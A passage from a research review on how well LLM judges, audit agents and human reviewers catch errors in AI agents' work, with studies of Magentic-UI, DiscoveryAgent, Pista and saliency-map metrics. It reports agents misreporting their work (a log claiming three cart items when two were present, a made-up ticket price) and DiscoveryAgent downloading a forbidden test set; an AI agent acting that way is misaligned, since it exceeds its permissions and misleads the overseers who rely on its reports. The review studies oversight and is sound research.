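The choice of statistic can change the conclusion. On 1,611 summaries of Java code, SWE-Judge correlated better with the combined human scores than any other metric Zhou and colleagues tried (Kendall's correlation was 0.36, against 0.18 for METEOR). But its average kappa with individual people was only 0.046, compared with 0.155 between people. A judge that always scores one point too high has a perfect correlation, but kappa counts every score as a disagreement. Agreement between people was also very low, and comparing a judge with labels this inconsistent can't establish much about whether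 the judge is good or bad. Crupi and colleagues had rejected a similar set of ratings, also from 226 developers, because the developers agreed so little.

### Judging the code itself

The same GPT-4-turbo did much worse when Crupi and colleagues asked it whether a function was correct and checked its verdicts by running tests. Kappa was 0.21 for Java and 0.10 for Python. The model passed half of the faulty Java functions. In Python it more often rejected correct code, accepting only 46% of the correct functions.

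The researchers then took 332 correct functions that GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had both accepted, and used a program to insert a bug into each. Both models rejected at least 88% of the altered versions. Testing GPT-4-turbo only on planted bugs would therefore have suggested that it misses about one in ten, but it missed half of the naturally occurring faults in Java. It may have rejected some of the altered functions because the code looked odd, since it also rejected 21% of Java functions and 36% of Python functions that the researchers had rewritten without changing their behavior.

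The tasks differ, so the contrast with the summary ratings is only suggestive. But it fits a general worry about using human ratings as the standard. A fluent, detailed summary may impress both a model and a person, while the way code reads has no effect on whether it passes a test.

### Biases

Earlier work cited by Crupi and colleagues found that automated judges of chatbots favour the answer presented first, longer answers and their own answers. Giving the judge one item at a time removes the bias towards the first answer and should reduce the bias towards longer ones.

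The evidence that automated judges favor their own descriptions of code is weak. For content adequacy, GPT-4-turbo rated its own Java summaries 0.13 points higher than people did, but rated the weakest model's summaries 0.63 points higher. However, people gave GPT-4-turbo's summaries an average of 4.68 out of 5, so it couldn't have overrated them by more than 0.32, and this limit can hide a preference.

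In a better test, Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase developers' commit messages, checked by hand that the meaning was the same, and then had GPT-4 score both versions. It scored the paraphrases 0.08 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4, for both what changed and why. In 25 other pairs to which people had given equal scores for what changed, GPT-4 scored the machine-written message 0.32 points higher. That difference is large for this scale, but 25 pairs are too few to be conclusive.

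Judges also seem more likely to reject correct code when a person wrote it. GPT-4-turbo rejected 47% of the human-written Java functions, all of which had passed their tests, but only 28% of correct Java functions overall. Crupi and colleagues suggest that human code is less natural to a model. If so, in a codebase with both human-written and model-written code, a judge might send reviewers to the wrong files.

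### Validations on agent logs

Commit messages and code summaries are explanations, but the outputs they describe are small. Zeng and colleagues took their changes from a dataset with a limit of 2,048 tokens, and Crupi and colleagues used single functions. Studies of agents use much longer records, but their judges mostly score the agent's work rather than its explanations.

*LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on series of about 33 linked questions about a dataset. One judge compared each answer with a reference answer. Another read the log of each turn the agent got wrong, along with the correct solution, and classified the failure. Jang and colleagues gave their judge the screenshots, actions and final answer from a phone task and asked whether the agent had succeeded.

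In *SCALECUA*, Lv, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to operate desktop software, using automatically generated tasks. The judges are programs that check the computer's final state, such as whether a file exists. Language models wrote these programs but do not judge the results themselves.

| Validation | What the judge assessed | Human-labelled cases | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
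| Xu and colleagues, answers | Agent's work | 450 answers | 93.1% | 0.86 |
| Xu and colleagues, failure types, people labelled blind | Cause of an error in the work | 200 errors | 81.5% | 0.75 |
| Xu and colleagues, failure types, people saw the judge's label | Cause of an error in the work | 200 errors | 89.0% | 0.87 |
| Jang and colleagues, whole log | Agent's work | 128 logs | 89% | 0.77 |
| Jang and colleagues, one step at a time | Agent's work | 128 logs | not given | 0.51–0.61 |
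| Lv and colleagues, program checks | Agent's work | probably 160 logs | 82.5% | not given |

Lv and colleagues report ten logs per application domain. Their tasks cover ten everyday and six scientific domains, which would make 160 logs, and 132 matches out of 160 would give exactly 82.5%.

None of these judges scored an explanation that someone else had written. Classifying failure types comes closest, because a label such as "state-management error" is a very short explanation of what went wrong, and the human labellers were checking whether it was right. A high figure in the other rows is evidence that a model can recognise a successful task, but only weak evidence that it would notice what a summary of the same log had left out.

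The two results from Jang and colleagues show how much splitting a log can matter. In the validation, the judge that scored every screenshot separately wrongly credited 188 criteria, against 79 for the judge that read the whole log. The step-by-step judge kept the highest score for each criterion, so one lenient verdict anywhere in the log was enough to pass. If the chance of wrongly crediting a criterion were 1% per screenshot, and the errors were independent, the chance over 50 screenshots would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%. Jang and colleagues kept the whole-log judge, but their logs have at most 50 steps. A log of 13 million tokens would have to be split, so a developer would need a better rule for combining the scores than taking the maximum.

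### What a high agreement figure can hide

Xu and colleagues chose 450 answers, half of which the judge had passed and half of which it had failed, so the resulting kappa applies only to a similar mixture. People found that 22 of the passed answers were wrong and 9 of the failed answers were right. In the full benchmark, the judge passed about 41% of answers. When the sample is weighted to match that rate, the judge catches about 93% of wrong answers and fails about 6% of right ones. The table shows how a judge with those error rates would perform if wrong answers became rarer.

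| Share of answers that are wrong | Agreement with people | Kappa | Share of the judge's flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% (the benchmark) | 94% | 0.87 | 96% |
| 10% | 94% | 0.72 | 63% |
| 2% | 94% | 0.36 | 24% |

Agreement stays the same to the nearest percentage point, but at a fault rate of 2%, about three quarters of the flags are false alarms. The fault rate in a diff or log that has already passed its tests is likely to be closer to the bottom row than the top. A small labelled sample can correct the estimated fault rate, as described earlier, but a reviewer still won't know which flags to ignore.

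A judge can also be less reliable on the overall verdict than its agreement on single criteria suggests. Suppose a log passes only if it meets all eight criteria, and the judge is right about each one 95% of the time. If its errors are independent, it will correctly pass only 0.95⁸, or 66%, of the logs that should pass. The iOSWorld tasks have 8.4 criteria on average, but Jang and colleagues avoid this problem by asking the judge for a single verdict on each task.

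The meaning of an agreement rate also depends on what the human labellers saw. Xu and colleagues' labellers saw the question, the reference answer and the agent's answer, which is all they needed to decide whether the answers matched. The 93.1% figure therefore measures how well a model compares two answers, and is almost no evidence of how well it reads a log. Agreement is even less informative if labellers rely on evidence that the judge has extracted. If the judge misses the one command that deleted a file, both it and the labeller will wrongly conclude that nothing was deleted.

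People may also agree with a judge because they know its verdict. In the study of failure types, agreement was 81.5% when people chose a label without knowing the judge's, and 89% when they saw the judge's label and supporting evidence and only had to accept or correct the label. The second condition used different cases and deliberately included some that were hard to classify, so the true effect of seeing the label could be larger than 7.5 points. Some of the extra agreement might be legitimate, since good evidence can change a person's mind. But agreement rates from people who review a judge's verdicts aren't comparable with rates from people who label independently.

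None of these statistics can detect errors that the judge and the labellers share. If ten of 100 logs contain a fault, and the judge and the labeller both flag only the four obvious ones, agreement is 100% and kappa is 1, yet both have missed 60% of the faults. Shared errors are a serious possibility because faults that are hard to find in a large output are probably hard for both. Only a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the output, such as a test result, a planted fault or a measured cause, can reveal these errors.

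### Agreement among judges

Developers who have no human labels sometimes report that several judges agree, or that one judge repeats its own verdicts. Both measure stability rather than accuracy. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, they agree on every case, but the vote is still right only 80% of the time, so the second and third judges add nothing.

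A judge that scores more consistently can still agree less with humans. In Zeng and colleagues' study, at the most deterministic setting, Qwen2.5 gave almost identical scores each time it rated the same message. Its scores for why the change was made had an average standard deviation of 0.02 points, compared with 0.38 for GPT-4. Yet GPT-4's scores correlated more strongly with developers' scores, at 0.78 against 0.67. CodeLlama 7B was an even worse judge in Crupi and colleagues' study. It gave nearly every summary 4 out of 5 for content adequacy, so its scores were very consistent but provided almost no information about the summaries.

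Lv and colleagues found that about 94.5% of their generated checking programs ran properly, but the programs' verdicts matched the experts' on only 82.5% of cases.

Agreement between automatic scores has the same limitation. In one study covered by Farjana and colleagues' review, a language-model judge's scores correlated at about 0.70 to 0.85 with embedding metrics but at only 0.25 to 0.45 with BLEU and ROUGE. This suggests that the judge and the embedding metrics respond to similar features of a text, but it doesn't establish that people would find those features useful.

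Combining judges can still help if their errors differ enough. On the 1,611 code summaries, SWE-Judge, which combines selected judging procedures, had a Kendall correlation of 0.36 with human labels, compared with 0.31 for a single simple prompt. But when Zhou and colleagues averaged all the procedures without selecting among them, the correlation was 0.30. All the procedures used the same small model, GPT-4o mini, so many of their errors probably had a common source.

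## Experiments in which people look for errors with an explanation in hand

Experiments that directly measure how well people audit require hours of skilled work, so they are small. The ones below had between 8 and 35 participants.

### How much people find on their own

How much an explanation helps human auditors depends on how much they find unaided. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, measured how many errors people find in code they know well and in code they have never seen. Each of their 35 participants (students, academics and professional developers) wrote one short Java method unaided and another with a chatbot's help. For a third method, they only read the task description. The experimenters then planted small changes in all three methods, such as a reversed condition or a number off by one, and asked participants to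 find them.

| Code | Planted changes found | Average time spent looking | Share of markings that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 2.4% |
| Written with the chatbot | 80% | 2 min 33 s | 3.4% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 12.7% |

Memory accounts for part of the gap. Participants said they remembered the original code for 59% of the changes they found in their own programs and 34% of those they found in the programs written with the chatbot. People who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task understood the resulting program significantly less well. The last row isn't exactly comparable with the others because the unseen program contained five planted changes, while the other programs contained four.

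Someone reviewing an agent's diff is usually in the same position as the participants in the last row, but with a lower chance of finding errors. These participants missed a third of the changes, even though they had only one method to read, had a description of what it should do, and knew that something was wrong with it.

Real reviews can be thousands of times larger. In *Code Review Comprehension*, Wurzel Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues (2025) watched ten reviewers, most of them very experienced, carry out 25 reviews from their own queues, the largest with 34,520 changed lines. The reviewers typically gathered context first, then simplified the job by limiting its scope or splitting the change into pieces of different difficulty. Nobody counted defects, so we can't tell from the study which strategies work. But the paper cites an earlier finding that reviewers are worse at detecting defects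 in the files that a review tool displays last, so a description that mentions some files early and others late, or never, probably also affects what people find.

### When the process looks reasonable

Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser, displays its log as a list of steps, with summaries in between and screenshots alongside. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three Microsoft studies of how well people check the agent's work, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm.

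In the first study, participants ran the agent on three errands and could step in at any time. The hardest errand was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong figure. In six of them, the agent had failed to find the youth ticket price and had estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them reached the right answer. Another participant, who was ordering pizza, read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, although the cart held two.

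In the second study, participants judged finished runs instead of using the agent live. They had to accept or reject each run using one of three new summaries. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation summary justified the answer in a short text, with phrases that linked to screenshots. The specification listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one the agent had satisfied. It then listed the assumptions behind the answer. For instance, when the agent estimated the price of museum memberships, it assumed that the buyer didn't want to bring guests.

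| Summary | Right about wrong answers | Right about correct answers | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 7 min 7 s |
| Citation | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 4 min 54 s |
| Specification | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 9 min 2 s |

With the flowchart, participants accepted most of the agent's wrong answers. The most common reason they gave was that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One participant wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done the same.

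The aquarium example shows how this happens. A flowchart of that run would show the agent opening a website, looking up ticket prices, looking up pass prices and subtracting one total from the other. Any careful person would take those steps, so a reader who judges the plan will approve it. The mistake is within one of the steps, where the agent couldn't find a price and made one up.

Evidence could mislead people in much the same way. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the summary showed "supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of." Several didn't open all the screenshots when a claim had more than one, and some believed they had checked thoroughly even though they had missed information.

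The ranking of the three summaries is much less certain than the reasons people gave. Each summary came with its own three tasks, only two of which had wrong answers, so one unusually obvious error could have put the specification ahead. The gap between the best and worst summaries is six judgments out of 23. People also spent longest with the specification and went back to the full log eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citation summary. They may have caught more errors with it because the format was awkward enough to send them back to the log.

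### A better display that caught no more errors

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues corrected the problem with the tasks. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary display and four with a new one, and the tasks rotated between the displays. The new display kept the full log and added the specification, with links from each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshots. A requirement was marked with a green tick if the agent had met it, a red cross if the evidence contradicted it, and a yellow question mark if it was unclear whether the agent had met it. Participants could use a browser freely and had a soft limit of five minutes per task.

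The published averages imply the counts in the first two rows of this table.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Overall accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The small rise in accuracy comes entirely from two correct answers. People caught the same number of errors with and without the new display. With it, they caught errors about 40 seconds faster and were more confident about the errors they missed.

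These results are all uncertain because there were so few judgments. If the judgments were independent, 13 out of 24 in both conditions would be compatible with a true difference of up to 28 percentage points in either direction. The confidence interval for the time saved includes zero. The interval for the extra confidence on missed errors barely excludes zero, running from 0.01 to 1.88 standard deviations.

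The extra confidence is still plausible, because the display repeated the log's errors in a more convincing form. The researchers prepared it by hand from the agent's own account of what it had done, so if the log wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display showed a green tick. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that a column of ticks may have added to people's confidence.

Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. Omissions were the hardest errors to find. One participant couldn't tell whether the agent had searched thoroughly: "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong." A list of requirements and assumptions helps people notice an omission only if whoever writes the list has thought of the missing item.

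The new display may have had a benefit that didn't show up in the results, because many participants used the browser to do the task themselves. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life. People usually can't redo the work when an output is large, so they depend more on the display. They might gain more from a good one, but its false ticks would also be more likely to mislead them.

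### Attention goes where the explanation points

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, ran a controlled experiment on code review. They wrote or adapted six small programs in both Java and Python, the longest with 528 lines, and planted 48 issues in them, from duplicated code and misleading documentation to logic bugs. Twenty-nine developers carried out 72 reviews. For each review, they either worked alone, started from a review by GPT-4, or started from a review that named every planted issue. The researchers had written this last review themselves and had a chatbot rephrase it, but told participants that it was generated automatically.

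Developers kept 89% of the issues that GPT-4 had raised. They reported more low-severity issues than developers who worked alone, but no more high-severity ones. They also saved no time, because they had to interpret each comment and check it against the code. Developers who started from a review mostly commented on the lines it mentioned, while those who worked alone commented on widely varying parts of the programs.

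GPT-4 is far behind the models of late 2026, and a current model would probably raise more of the serious issues itself. The effect on attention may persist with better models, since it also appeared with the review that included all the planted issues. It did little harm in that condition, but when a review catches most faults rather than all of them, a reviewer who looks only at the places it flags will miss the rest.

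Counting all issues together would probably have made the automated review look successful. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) similarly warns that if a tool shifts reviewers from functional defects towards maintainability problems, an average over both types can make it look as though the tool helped people find defects faster.

Confidence didn't rise in this experiment, unlike in the third Microsoft study. Tufano and colleagues suggest that a list of possible problems doesn't help the reader understand the program. Another difference is that a review comment is a reason for doubt, while a green tick means there is nothing to worry about.

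The same trade-off would apply to a doctor checking an automatic outline of a tumour with an uncertainty map, which highlights the parts of the outline where the network was least sure. Suppose, purely for illustration, that doctors find 50% of errors without the map. With it, they find 90% of the errors in highlighted areas and 20% of those elsewhere, because they look there less. If a share c of all errors lies in highlighted areas, the share they find is

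0.9 × c + 0.2 × (1 − c) = 0.2 + 0.7c

The map helps overall only if c is above about 43%. When c is 70%, the doctors find 69% of all errors. When it is 30%, they find 41%, which is fewer than they would find without a map. Even when the doctors find more errors in total, the errors the network was confident about become harder to find, and some of those may be the most dangerous. An experiment with such a map would therefore have to count errors inside and outside the highlighted areas separately.

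### A searchable record for a machine auditor

Summaries, ticks and review comments show the reader only part of the work. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a set of AI agents that carries out long computational research projects and keeps a full record of them. For every query, the system saves a checkpoint with the question, the result, the agents' conversations and the running report. It also keeps a version history of the code. A separate AI audit agent, which takes no part in the research, can search this record to trace a claim back to its evidence.

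The first experiment tested the record with no people involved. Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from the final report of a project on classifying variable stars, and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. The alterations included inflating a number, removing a caveat, and describing a validation that never took place. An auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol, labelled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain. The researchers repeated this with five different selections of altered claims.

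The auditor model picked out the altered claims with an F1 of 0.965 when it had the full record and 0.268 when it had only the report.

The second figure is probably low because only the label "misrepresented" counted as a detection, and an auditor with no evidence has good reason to answer "uncertain". Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, but the lower score of 0.268 doesn't show that the auditor's judgments were worse than guessing. If at least half its flags were right, it caught about four or five of the 25 altered claims. The comparison mostly measures how much it helps to have evidence to check against.

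It is a convincing measure of that, because the auditor and the altered claims stayed the same and only the record changed. However, every altered claim contradicted the record by design, so this is largely a test of looking things up. If DiscoveryAgent had used a bad method and described it accurately, the right label would have been "supported". Queen and colleagues say that the results don't measure scientific correctness.

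Altered claims were also far more common than they would be in practice. If the auditor's mistakes were split evenly between altered and sound claims, it wrongly flagged about 3.5% of the sound ones. At that rate, nearly two thirds of its flags would be false alarms in reports where one claim in 50 was false.

Keeping a complete record wasn't enough by itself. The same auditor did worse on the records of two other systems, even when they contained the evidence. In a report by Kosmos, another AI research system, the share of data available in one wavelength band had been changed from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six audits caught this, because the relevant summary pointed to another file for the true figure. In a report by a general coding agent, the alteration removed a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose its model and to evaluate it. All three audits missed this. The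 evidence was scattered across separate experiments, and no single entry connected the pieces.

### Human reviewers with an audit agent

In the second experiment, people worked with the same kind of record. Queen and colleagues had AI agents write up an unfinished DiscoveryAgent project on protein mutations as a paper. Language models then proposed 75 misrepresentations. The researchers removed duplicates and those that were easy or almost impossible to find, then inserted the remaining 36 into the paper. Eight machine-learning researchers, split at random into two groups of four, each had an hour to review it.

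| | Paper and code | Paper, code, checkpoints and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 4 | 4 |
| Problems reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Inserted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Reported problems that matched an inserted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

An average of 0.25 means one of the four people without the audit agent found one error and the other three found none. The difference between the groups is large, but the two groups had only eight people in total. Even a result in which everyone in one group found more errors than everyone in the other would occur in about one in 35 random splits if the tools made no difference.

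A more serious problem is that the groups differed in both tools and records. The first group had no checkpoints, and the rules barred it from all AI tools, including chatbots and AI features in code editors. The second group had the checkpoints and a language model to search them. The second group's advantage could come from the checkpoints, the audit agent's design, or simply having a capable model that reads code quickly. Most reviewers in late 2026 would have such a model anyway. A third group with the paper, the code and an ordinary coding agent would have shown how much DiscoveryAgent itself adds.

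The better group still found only 3.5 of 36 errors, a recall of about 10%, while the machine auditor in the first experiment found nearly all the altered claims it had to judge. Part of this gap is to be expected, because the figures come from different projects with different errors, and the second experiment left out the easy ones. But it probably also matters that the machine auditor had to give a verdict on every claim in a numbered list, while the people received a whole paper and had to decide for themselves what to ask about.

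This experiment had no condition with AI alone, although *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* calls for studies that compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. If an audit agent working through every claim in the paper had found 20 of the 36 errors, leaving the choice of questions to people would have been the weak point. This possibility is worth testing because Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which combining people with AI gave worse results on average than not combining them.

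The experiment also didn't measure how often reviewers raised false alarms. Nineteen of the 33 problems that the second group reported matched no inserted error. Some of these may have been real flaws in the machine-written paper, and others may have been false alarms. The matching seems sound. GPT-5.6 Sol did it five times without being told which group each reviewer belonged to, and it gave the same answer every time for 53 of the 54 reported problems.

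Audit agents also found errors that nobody had planted. One traced suspiciously convenient data in the protein project to a download of the test set, which DiscoveryAgent's instructions had forbidden, and identified the round in which it happened. The team went back to the checkpoint before that round and continued with tighter controls. In a genetics project, an audit found that DiscoveryAgent had grouped genes into families by the first letters of their names, which made no biological sense and compromised that round's conclusion. These cases are good evidence that audit agents can expose errors in the research itself, which the first experiment didn't test. They can't be used to calculate a success rate, because nobody knows how many such errors the audits missed.

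### Explanations that the reader can question

Unlike a flowchart or a summary, an interactive explanation can stay short and still supply the detail that a particular reader wants. It can also be corrected when the reader raises a doubt. In one of the DiscoveryAgent sessions, the audit agent flagged a numerical inconsistency, then withdrew the claim after the reviewer pointed to a figure that seemed to contradict it. A static list would have kept the false alarm. But an agent that gives way to a mistaken reviewer will also withdraw correct warnings.

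*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) describes Pista, an agent that works in Microsoft Excel and stops after each significant step. It shows the formula and the cells affected and explains the step, which the user can question or change before Pista continues. Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, did one financial task with Pista and another with a version that made all its changes at once and then summarised them.

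| Measure | What kind of evidence it is | Pista | All changes at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues detected per session | Error detection, counted from recordings | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Share of requirements met | Quality of the finished spreadsheet | 53% | 50% |
| Relevant points in users' accounts of what the agent did | Comprehension, coded by researchers | 4.38 | 2.94 |
| Helpfulness, control, ease of identifying changes | Self-report | higher | lower |

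The clearest differences are in what participants reported. They found Pista significantly more helpful and said its changes were easier to identify and follow. Their accounts of what the agent had done were also significantly richer, which is better evidence than a rating.

The evidence on error detection is thin. The difference was six issues over 16 sessions, and Sabouri and colleagues report no significance test for it. The count includes issues the tool detected as well as those users detected. Nobody planted the errors, so their total number is unknown and may have differed between the two versions. Sabouri and colleagues conclude that users caught errors they would have missed in a finished spreadsheet, but this conclusion is based on what participants said, and the finished spreadsheets were about equally good with both versions.

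One participant, however, trusted Pista more and so "didn't feel the need to be as thorough." Checking less thoroughly was risky, because barely half the requirements were met on average.

Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, compared the two styles more directly at WirelessCar, a Swedish software company. Ten reviewers each handled two real pull requests. An assistant opened one review with a summary and a list of possible problems, and in the other it waited for the reviewer to ask it something. The researchers designed the second version partly because of earlier evidence that highlighted lines can draw reviewers away from other important code.

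Most reviewers preferred the version that offered comments before they asked, especially for large or unfamiliar changes. Some preferred to ask questions when they knew the code well. One worried about missing problems that weren't on the assistant's list: "I would focus on those improvements a lot." Another guessed that a team that misses ten issues today might miss two with such a tool. The study relied on interviews and observation and did not count defects, so it doesn't show which version helped people find more.

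A reviewer suggested having the assistant summarise the change, then looking for problems unaided, and only then asking the assistant whether there are any more. This could avoid the worst drawbacks of both approaches, and it keeps the assistant's list from steering the first search. An experiment could easily test this by planting faults and giving every reviewer the same list, either before or after their own search.

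Questions help only if the reader knows what to ask. In an earlier study by Sabouri and colleagues, all eight participants wanted a "second pair of eyes", and they were often unsure which parts of the agent's work to check. Pista therefore suggests questions, but at most about half the participants used the suggestions. Investigators in AuditBench also often ignored useful tools. A reader who finds a process reasonable has no reason to ask about it, so readers could miss the aquarium error with a question-and-answer tool as easily as with a flowchart.

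None of these experiments isolates the effect of questioning. Pista also added pauses, visible formulas and editing. The audit agent came with extra records, and the WirelessCar study did not count errors. A clean test would give two groups the same output, record and summary, and let only one group ask questions.

### Overreliance and what people prefer

Explanations can make people accept wrong outputs for two reasons that call for different remedies. One is that the explanation is persuasive, as in the Microsoft studies, where it was a sensible plan or a tick beside a requirement the agent hadn't met. The other is the effort of checking. Sabouri and colleagues cite research by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people relied too much on AI when checking seemed to take more effort than it was worth, and did so less when an explanation made checking easy. Linking each claim to the exact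 line of a log reduces that effort, but it doesn't help people catch errors in the log itself, such as an entry of three items for a cart that holds two.

Another remedy is to make people think before they accept an answer. Sabouri and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which this reduced overreliance, but people preferred the less demanding systems even though they did worse with them. Choosing a design by how helpful people rate it could therefore lead to choosing one they do worse with.

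Leaving aside the original full log, participants in the second Microsoft study liked the specification best and the flowchart least, and their accuracy on wrong answers followed the same order. They liked the full log even less than the flowchart, but ranked it first when asked which display would best help them check an answer.

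## Studies that measure both a proxy and human performance

A proxy metric can replace experiments with human reviewers only if someone has checked it against human performance. Several studies have tested how people perform with explanations, scored the same explanations with proxy metrics, and compared the results. Most of these studies used heat maps for image classifiers.

### What a valid proxy has to do

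A valid proxy gives the higher score to the explanation with which reviewers find more faults. A correlation can be converted into how often this happens. If both measures are normally distributed and their correlation is r, the member of a random pair with the higher proxy score also has the better human result with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

A correlation of zero gives a probability of 50%, 0.5 gives 67%, and 0.8 gives 80%. For Kendall's τ, the probability is (1 + τ)/2.

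A valid proxy must also still identify the better explanations once designers optimise for it. Suppose a team scores descriptions of diffs by the share of changed files they mention. When engineers write the descriptions without knowing about the score, a high share may well be a sign of careful work. But a model trained to maximise the score can list every file name without explaining any of the changes. The team can only find out whether this has happened by repeating the human audit with the optimised explanations.

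### Across methods and across cases

Researchers can correlate a proxy with human performance across several explanation methods, using each method's average scores, or across individual cases, such as images, within one method. A correlation across cases can be high just because some cases are easy. In this invented example, people check image labels using heat map A or B, and the proxy is the map's overlap with the object.

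| | Overlap, map A | Overlap, map B | People right, map A | People right, map B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large objects | 0.60 | 0.70 | 90% | 85% |
| Small objects | 0.10 | 0.20 | 60% | 55% |

Overlap and accuracy correlate above 0.9 across the four combinations. Yet for both object sizes, map B scores higher on the proxy, while people do better with map A.

Comparing averages across methods avoids this problem if every method explains the same images, but few studies test enough methods. With six methods, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test, so the two rankings can differ by at most two separate swaps of neighbouring methods. A correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, happens by chance 3.3% of the time. For the next possible value, 0.829, the figure is 5.8%. With three methods, even perfect agreement happens by chance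 one time in six.

A result that misses the threshold is just as inconclusive, because an observed correlation of zero across six methods is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.8.

### People deciding whether a label is right

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) used a task close to auditing. Their 320 lay participants saw a photograph with a classifier's label and confidence, then accepted or rejected the label. Some also saw a heat map from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best preserve the class score. Others also saw either a heat map from a program that finds prominent objects without using the classifier, or the three most similar training images with that label.

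On ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, people were right 72.4% of the time with the confidence score alone, 72.6% with Grad-CAM, 73.9% with Extremal Perturbation, 72.1% with the object finder and 76.1% with the similar images. A good faithfulness metric should rank Grad-CAM well above the object finder, which ignores the classifier, but people did about equally well with both.

The three proxies compared a heat map with a box a person had drawn around the object. One checked whether the map's brightest point was inside the box, one computed intersection over union, and one checked whether that value exceeded 0.5. Nguyen and colleagues correlated each proxy with people's accuracy across individual images. The correlations were 0.21, 0.22 and 0.15 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet. They ranged from −0.12 to 0.07 for Grad-CAM on photographs of dog breeds and for Extremal Perturbation on both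 collections. Even the highest correlation, 0.22, corresponds to correctly ordering a pair of images by people's accuracy only 57% of the time.

These low figures are partly due to noise. Each method had roughly 30 users, who answered 30 scored questions each about a pool of 450 images, so the accuracy for each image is estimated from about two people's answers. If two people's results on the same image correlated at 0.2, even a perfect proxy would correlate at only 0.58 with their average.

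The correlations also cover only photographs that the classifier labelled correctly, because the boxes outline the true object. Successful auditing requires people to accept correct labels and detect wrong ones, and the correlations show only how well the proxies predict the first.

### People predicting the model's answer

Other studies count how often people correctly predict what a model will answer. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested 1,150 people in experiments with three classifiers. One told huskies from wolves using the background, one sorted leaves into two plant families, and one often confused red foxes with kit foxes. Participants studied 15 images with the model's answers, in three batches, and after each batch predicted its answers for seven new images. Some saw heat maps while studying, but nobody saw them during the tests.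 The study measured a method's usefulness by dividing the accuracy of people who had studied its maps by the accuracy of people who had studied without any.

Heat maps helped people with the husky and leaf tasks, but no method helped with the fox task. Colin and colleagues describe the relation between deletion score and usefulness as weak and possibly negative, and the least useful methods on the first two tasks had some of the best deletion scores. Insertion and a third faithfulness metric predicted usefulness no better. With only six methods compared, a moderate correlation is still possible, but these results give developers no reason to rely on the metrics.

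Another proxy tracked human performance better. A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the model's output, but not which features of those parts mattered. If it highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, and the ears look alike, the reader learns little. Colin and colleagues therefore cut out the most highlighted patches and used a neural network to measure how similar the patches from the two classes looked. The less similar the patches, the more useful the method should be.

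| Method | Huskies: usefulness | Huskies: patch similarity | Leaves: usefulness | Leaves: patch similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 0.241 | 1.10 | 0.312 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 0.282 | 1.10 | 0.277 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 0.285 | 1.13 | 0.286 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 0.292 | 1.11 | 0.411 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 0.304 | 1.13 | 0.334 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 0.309 | 1.05 | 0.440 |

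The rank correlation is −0.99 for the huskies, where the two rankings match apart from a tie, but only −0.26 for the leaves. Pooling all three tasks gives an ordinary correlation of about −0.75, but much of that comes from the fox task, where every method had high similarity and low usefulness. The score may therefore be more useful for predicting which tasks suit heat maps than for choosing a heat map for a given task.

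Colin and colleagues suggest that heat maps may stop helping above a certain similarity. The leaf results don't fit this well, because Integrated Gradients significantly helped people on the leaves with a similarity of 0.411, slightly above the highest value for the foxes.

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025), about 166 graduates in information and communication technology each used one of three kinds of heat map. In each of 12 trials, they looked at three images of a class with their heat maps, estimated how often the classifier was right about that class, and predicted which of six more images it would label correctly.

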